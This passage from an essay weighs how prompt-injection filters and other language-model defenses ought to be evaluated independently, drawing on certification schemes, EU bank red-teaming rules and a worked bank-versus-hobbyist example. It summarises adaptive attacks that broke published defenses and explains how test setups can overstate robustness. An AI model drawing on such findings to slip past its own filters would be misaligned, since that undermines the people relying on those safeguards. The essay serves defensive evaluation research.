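If all five hold, requiring an independent evaluator should make a pass much more believable.

### Do the premises hold?

Re-tests by outsiders show that developers' tests of published defenses overstate robustness. Some of the overstatement occurs even without a clever attacker. A developer often tests a prompt injection filter on examples held back from the same collections used to train it, so the filter can score well by recognizing quirks of those collections. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which filters scored several points higher on such tests than on a collection not used in training.

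Showing that separation removes part of the problem is harder, because effort and skill probably explain most of the gap between reported and re-tested robustness. In the invented figures used earlier, weak defenses passed their authors' test 80% of the time and a good outsider's test 30% of the time. Suppose skill and effort account for 40 of those 50 points and independence for 10. After a defense passes its authors' test, a reader can be 12% confident that it is robust. Requiring independence alone raises this to 13%, requiring skill and effort alone raises it to 21%, and requiring all three raises it to 26%. On these assumptions, requiring an outside evaluator without also requiring skill and effort would add very little.

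Independence may matter more than that. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson calls reviews by people who want a system to pass "essentially useless" compared with serious attempts to break it. The claim seems too strong, because Google's staff found and published weaknesses in defenses on their own model, though other people had devised most of those defenses.

Outsiders can have enough skill, access and motive to test defenses, but the work is expensive. Schwinn and colleagues predicted in 2025 that few people would re-test language model defenses, because the models are expensive to run and automated attacks on them are inefficient. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve such defenses later that year, but most of that team worked for leading AI companies, so the prediction may still hold for researchers without such backing. AI agents should lower the cost. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection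 Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive setups.

The premise of an agreed threat holds much less well in machine learning. A FIPS 140 tester knows which keys an erase command has to remove, and a smartcard laboratory can score an attack's difficulty in points. Image researchers conventionally limit how far an attacker may change each pixel, but real attackers can ignore that limit. Even a mathematical proof of robustness depends on such a limit. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that a "certified" defense guarantees only that no change within a given distance will alter the classifier's answer. Rotating the image is unlikely to fall within that distance. The guarantee can also hold for an image that someone has already tampered with, in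 which case it applies to the wrong answer.

Language model researchers have no agreed distance, and many rely on a second model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Schwinn and colleagues cite 2024 research in which such judges were often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) warns that the choice of judge can reverse the conclusion about whether a defense works. Today's judges are presumably better, but two laboratories using different judges could still reach opposite conclusions about the same defense.

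Success is easier to define when the attacker hides instructions in a document, because testers can check whether the agent carried them out, for example by sending a payment. In *BrowseSafe++*, the testers define success before each attack and then check the agent's final answer, changes to its test environment, or both.

A pass mark based on the attacker's success rate means little unless the evaluator also states how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1% per attempt, the chance is about 10% after 100 attempts but 63% after 1,000. The pass mark also has to limit false alarms, because a filter can reduce the attacker's success rate to zero by blocking everything.

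The last premise, that results stay true, is no stronger than the others. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes the model or the software around it. Outsiders may not be able to tell what a change did. For example, in 2023 researchers showed that attacks developed on open models also worked on leading commercial ones, and some of the commercial models soon began to resist them. Schwinn and colleagues say it is unclear whether those models became more robust in general or whether the improvement depends on obscurity.

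Attacks also improve while a defense stays the same. The MetaSecAlign paper appeared in July 2025, and by October Nasr's team had broken the defense. Attacks on locks improve too, but more slowly. According to Anderson, insurers' laboratories in some countries, such as Germany, have been willing to withdraw certificates as attacks got better, while American ones seem reluctant, perhaps for fear of being sued. He also complains that neither Common Criteria nor FIPS 140 can cope with products that get monthly security patches.

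Because the premises are so uneven, the precedents support only a modest claim. When a defense passes a skilled outsider's evaluation, that result is stronger evidence than a pass from its own authors, but only for the version tested, against the stated attacker, and for a limited time.

### The rules one at a time

| Rule | Verdict | For a machine learning defense |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the designer tests | Carries over | The authors attack first, then outsiders do |
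| Nobody who helped design a product may test it | Needs changing | The authors disclose what they know but don't help plan the attack |
| A second reviewer checks the evaluator's work | Carries over | The reviewer also checks the scoring and the test setup |
| Scrutiny rises with the possible harm | Needs changing | The level belongs to each use, not to the defense |
| A register lists every attempt | Needs changing | It records goals and budgets, and includes attacks that failed |
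| The evaluator follows a script | Fails as proof of resistance | Scripts can show that a defense is weak |
| Approval expires | Needs changing | Events end it, as well as dates |

The easiest rule to keep is that the people who attack a defense should be separate from those who designed it. This rule shouldn't discourage authors from attacking their own work. Nasr and colleagues urge them to try, since the designer is often in the best position to find a defense's weaknesses. The authors' attempts then count as part of development, and the outside attackers continue from where the authors stopped.

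FIPS 140 bars anyone from testing a product they helped design. This rule can't carry over to machine learning defenses without changes, because a good adaptive attack uses what the designers know. When Nasr's team attacked the defense MELON, they succeeded 76% of the time without explicit knowledge of how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the paper and code. A rule that kept attackers and designers entirely apart would make some defenses look stronger than they are.

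Disclosure without joint design would work better. The authors would hand over the code, the trained model and a record of the attacks they had tried, and answer questions in writing. The attackers would choose their attacks without the authors' help, and would not help repair the defense until the test was over. An attacker who then helped with the repair would leave the next test to someone else.

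European banks already undergo tests much like this. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) governs staged attacks on the live systems of important financial firms. If testers get stuck and the regulator agrees, a small team at the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as information or access to an internal network. The staff who defend the bank normally don't know about the test while it is running. Afterward, they replay the attack and work on the weaknesses with the testers.

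The second reviewer has more to check than a Common Criteria certifier does. An attack can break the rules it was supposed to follow, as the one on Fort's image classifier did, and a bug can make a defense look stronger than it is. Nasr and colleagues checked every attack by hand to make sure it had not just exploited a flaw in the scoring.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a subtler error in a test of a guardrail that makes a model refuse bad requests. With the same attack, prompts, defense and judge, the guardrail had a statistically significant benefit in either three of four comparisons or none, depending only on which text filled one internal slot. A stronger attack wouldn't have exposed this, so the reviewer has to check what the testers let the defense read.

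A reviewer also needs some power to enforce the rules. In its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), the European Central Bank sets out how it oversees these tests at the largest banks. A test manager independent of the bank's own team watches for departures from the rules. The central bank can then refuse to attest that the test met the requirements, or make the bank repeat it. Academic conferences have nothing comparable, but their reviewers could at least ask for a random sample of the attacks, including failed ones, and rerun them.

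IEC 61508 and DO-178C set the level of scrutiny for a function in a known system. The developers of a general-purpose filter can't know where people will install it, so whoever deploys it has to set the level. The deployer may be too optimistic, as Boeing was when it rated an unwanted MCAS activation as only "major". ISO 26262 partly addresses this problem by requiring the most independent kind of review for the hazard analysis at every level. A deployer could likewise have an outsider check the rating, even if its own staff did all the later testing.

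Registration would have to cover attackers as well as developers, since failed attacks rarely get published. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* includes a protocol that could serve as a template. The protocol names the defenses and benchmarks, assumes the attacker knows the defense's policy, and measures how much useful work the system can still do. It states beforehand what each outcome would mean. The register shouldn't fix the attack methods in advance, because an attacker who has to follow a plan can't adapt.

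The re-tests showed why passing a scripted test is not evidence that a defense resists attack. Nasr and colleagues add that defenses with almost perfect benchmark scores are often unusually easy to defeat with new attacks. But a defense that fails a scripted test is certainly weak, and finding that out takes very little effort. Developers can also save every attack that has worked and rerun them all after each update to check that old weaknesses haven't come back.

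An expiry date alone isn't enough when a developer may replace the model next week. Brundage and colleagues propose combining occasional thorough assessments of things that change slowly, reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of things that change fast. Financial regulators already use a similar mixture. FMA's *DORA*, the Austrian regulator's summary of European requirements, lists tests after larger changes, incidents or upgrades, tests at least once a year for critical systems, and a staged attack every three years at the most important firms.

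### One filter in two places

Suppose a small company publishes a filter that screens a language model's inputs for hidden instructions. A hobbyist puts it in a tool that reads newsletters and writes a daily digest. A malicious newsletter might get a scam link into the digest, but the tool can't send messages or spend money. A year later, a bank installs the same filter in front of an assistant that reads customers' emails and makes payments.

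The amounts below are suggestions, not figures from any standard.

| | Newsletter tool | Bank assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A volunteer who didn't write the filter, helped by an AI agent | An outside team, including someone who has broken language model defenses before |
| Budget | A weekend and $200 of computing | Twelve weeks and $250,000, including computing |
| Access | The code and the filter's scores | The same, plus the bank's prompts and settings and a full working copy of the assistant |
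| Reviewer | Anyone willing to rerun the attacks | A specialist from another firm, who reports to the regulator as well as the bank |
| Payer | The hobbyist | The bank |
| Retest trigger | A new filter or model, or any new power to act | Any change to the filter, model, prompts or tools; a published attack on a similar filter; an incident; or one year |

A hobbyist could ask a friend to attack the tool's defenses, since little depends on the result and a formal evaluation would cost more than the tool is worth. The most important reason to repeat the test is that the tool has gained a new ability to act, such as sending email, because this changes the risk even if the filter is unchanged.

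A passing result for the newsletter tool is almost no evidence about security at the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US regulators, suggests further analysis whenever a bank extends a model beyond its original use. It also calls for banks to validate products they buy. But the guidance isn't binding, and it excludes generative AI. If the filter is an ordinary classifier, the guidance might therefore cover it but not the language model behind it. Testing the filter alone would be a mistake, since an attack has to get past the filter and also work on the model.

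European rules require the active phase of a staged attack on a bank to last at least twelve weeks. That test covers the bank's critical functions through at least three scenarios, so the testers might spend only a few days on the filter, or none. The European Commission also requires an outside team to have a leader with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two other members with two years each. These people may be excellent at breaking into networks but never have attacked a language model, so the table lists experience of attacking language models as a separate requirement.

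The bank is a better choice than the filter's vendor to pay for the evaluation, because the bank loses money when a fraudulent payment goes through. This is true only to the extent that the bank has to refund its customers. If it can blame them instead, as British banks did in disputes over card payments, it may want a certificate more than an accurate evaluation.

The number of false alarms also differs between the two uses. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, a hobbyist who receives 20 newsletters a day loses one every five days. A bank that receives a million harmless emails a month would lose 10,000 of them. Its managers would want to make the filter less sensitive, so a change of sensitivity has to count as a change to the filter. Otherwise the bank could pass the test with a strict setting and then run a lenient one.

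On current evidence, the attackers would probably get past the filter. Nasr's team attacked four filters, and all four failed most of the time. The attacks still worked when the team combined several filters. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports that every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets. The only setup that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary program code to check the model's output before the user saw it.

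The attacker learned as it went, so those attacks weren't independent random draws. If they had been, the true leak rate would very likely be below one in 5,000, but that figure doesn't account for attacks the attacker never thought of. A program can also search for a known secret more easily than it can recognize a fraudulent payment. Still, the bank would probably gain more from a rule in ordinary code, such as requiring a customer's confirmation before paying anyone new, than from a better filter. An evaluator should be free to reach that conclusion, so the vendor shouldn't be able to limit the test to its own product.

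### Stating who tested a defense

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a particular use. If it relies on a test, it should name the testers and their ties, not just call the test independent. *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a paper that proposes a prompt injection filter, lists an "independent evaluation" on three academic benchmarks. The test data were independent because the authors hadn't used those benchmarks to design the filter, but they ran the tests themselves. There is no sign of deception, since they reported unflattering results, with a ceiling of 35% to 45% on subtle hidden instructions. But a reader who saw only the word "independent" could think that someone else had tried to break the filter.

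For the bank's filter, an adequate statement might read as follows, with invented details:

> Three employees of an outside security firm attacked version 3.2 of the filter, at the sensitivity the bank uses, as part of the complete payment assistant. They had the source code, the filter's scores and the vendor's record of earlier attacks, and they chose their own methods. None had helped design the filter, but one worked for the vendor until 2024. The bank paid a fixed fee and could not veto findings. In twelve weeks they caused an unauthorized payment in 3 of 40 scenarios, with up to 1,000 attempts at each. The filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of genuine emails. A reviewer from a second firm reran all three successes and ten of the failures. One earlier test, of version 3.1, ended in failure. This result lapses on June 1, or sooner if the bank changes the filter, the model, the prompts or the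 assistant's tools.

This takes about a minute to read and covers the technical, managerial and financial ties separately. It also lets readers disagree about how much the ties matter. A reader can discount the result if they distrust former employees, or object that 1,000 attempts is too few.

The same format works for a research paper, where the statement might be only two sentences long: "The authors designed and ran all the attacks. Nobody else has tested this defense." Such a statement is respectable, and it is more informative than a robustness table without it.

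### The case for letting anyone attack

Some security researchers would abandon licensed laboratories, publish the code and pay anyone who breaks the defense. They argue that a laboratory gets its fee whether or not it finds a flaw, while a bounty hunter is paid only for finding one. *Assurance and Sustainability* gives several examples of this working well. NASA paid contractors a bonus for every bug they found in software for human spaceflight. Google's Project Zero looks for flaws in products that Google relies on and in competitors' products, and publishes them after 90 days' notice, which gets more than 97% of them fixed.

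An open contest also avoids many of the weaknesses of certification. The developer can't choose a lenient attacker when everyone may attack. People with different habits are less likely to overlook the same flaw, and organizers can rerun the contest whenever the model changes. A bounty also puts a rough price on security. Apple offers $1 million for a certain kind of attack on the iPhone's operating system, and Anderson treats that as a significant measure of how hard the attack is. The record of machine learning defenses fits this view, since nearly all the successful attacks came from unlicensed outsiders with access to papers and code.

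The main difficulty is that an open invitation to attack a defense doesn't oblige anyone to try. Anderson accepts that volunteers prefer interesting code, such as cryptography, to dull code, such as device drivers, and that serious flaws in open software can go unnoticed for years. Most published image defenses have probably never faced a serious outside attack, even when the code is public. An unclaimed bounty might mean that the defense is strong, that nobody tried, or that a thief could earn more by using the attack, for example by stealing $1 million from a bank instead of claiming a $10,000 prize.

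Anderson says that in the standard statistical model of how testing finds bugs, publishing the code helps attackers and defenders equally. Even a huge testing effort may achieve little. In his example, a product has a million independent bugs, of which defenders find 100,000 and an attacker finds ten. The defenders have only a 10% chance of knowing about any particular one of the attacker's bugs, and practically no chance of knowing about all ten. Real flaws are often related, so one repair removes many of them, and publishing the code then does more good. Prompt injection seems closer to the case of independent bugs, since blocking one wording usually leaves countless others.

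To compare the two approaches, someone could give the same mix of famous, obscure and boring defenses to licensed laboratories and to an open contest, with the same total budget for each. Open attack would be better if the contest found more of the serious flaws, including those that criminals later used. Laboratories would be better if contestants concentrated on a few famous defenses and ignored the rest. Until someone runs that experiment, open attack seems the better choice for published research, where the code can be public and money is short. The bank needs a team that has committed to examining its defenses, though it could also offer a bounty.

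### The case for a strong internal team

The other rival view is that a capable team inside the company is better than a weak outside evaluator. Insiders know the system, can read everything and are still there when the model changes. An outside firm that attacks the system for twelve weeks may have left before the next version appears. Because results go out of date quickly, staying on is a serious advantage. A weak outside evaluation can also be worse than none if readers trust a passing result.

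The Federal Reserve's guidance is probably the best official statement of this view. It calls for "effective challenge" from people who have enough expertise, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organization to get things changed. Under the guidance, the quality of a review depends on its rigor and effectiveness, not on the reviewers' position in the organization.

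Standing is the hardest of the three to secure. The Boeing employee who questioned MCAS's reliance on one sensor didn't get the design changed. An internal AI team needs the power to delay a release, and managers who have promised it that power may regret doing so when a competitor launches first. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the earlier guidance covered reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers in detail, and that the new version plays down this kind of independence. The deleted parts described what lets an employee be rigorous when the boss would prefer otherwise, though rigor may still matter more than structure.

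In some of the best examples of internal review, the reviewers were also more separate from the designers than the word "internal" suggests. IBM had teams in New York and North Carolina that tried to break each other's cryptography, and Sandia National Laboratories and the National Security Agency competed to find flaws in each other's nuclear control designs. These reviewers shared an employer or a government, but they wanted their rivals to fail. A large AI company could copy this by having two teams attack each other's defenses and rewarding successful attacks.

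European law takes a middle position. Financial firms may use their own staff for staged attacks but must use outsiders for every third test, while the most significant banks may use only outsiders (text reproduced in Springlex, 2022). The European Commission counts a mixed team as internal, so a firm can't satisfy the requirement by adding one consultant. It also requires internal testers to have worked for the firm or its group's technology provider for at least a year, presumably so that they know the systems and weren't hired just for the test.

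Researchers could compare internal and outside teams most fairly by planting known weaknesses in a defense, letting both teams attack it, and counting what each found and reported. They would also need to record what managers did next, because an internal team that finds every flaw is no better than a weak outside team if nothing changes as a result. The strongest evidence for internal teams would be a record of releases they had delayed or stopped.

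The European rule will produce some evidence without an experiment. If the external testers in every third test regularly find serious flaws that two rounds of internal testing missed, the case for internal teams will look weaker. If they rarely do, regulators could reasonably let more firms rely on their own staff. The comparison will be imperfect because systems and attacks change between tests, and others could learn from the results only if regulators published them in anonymous form.
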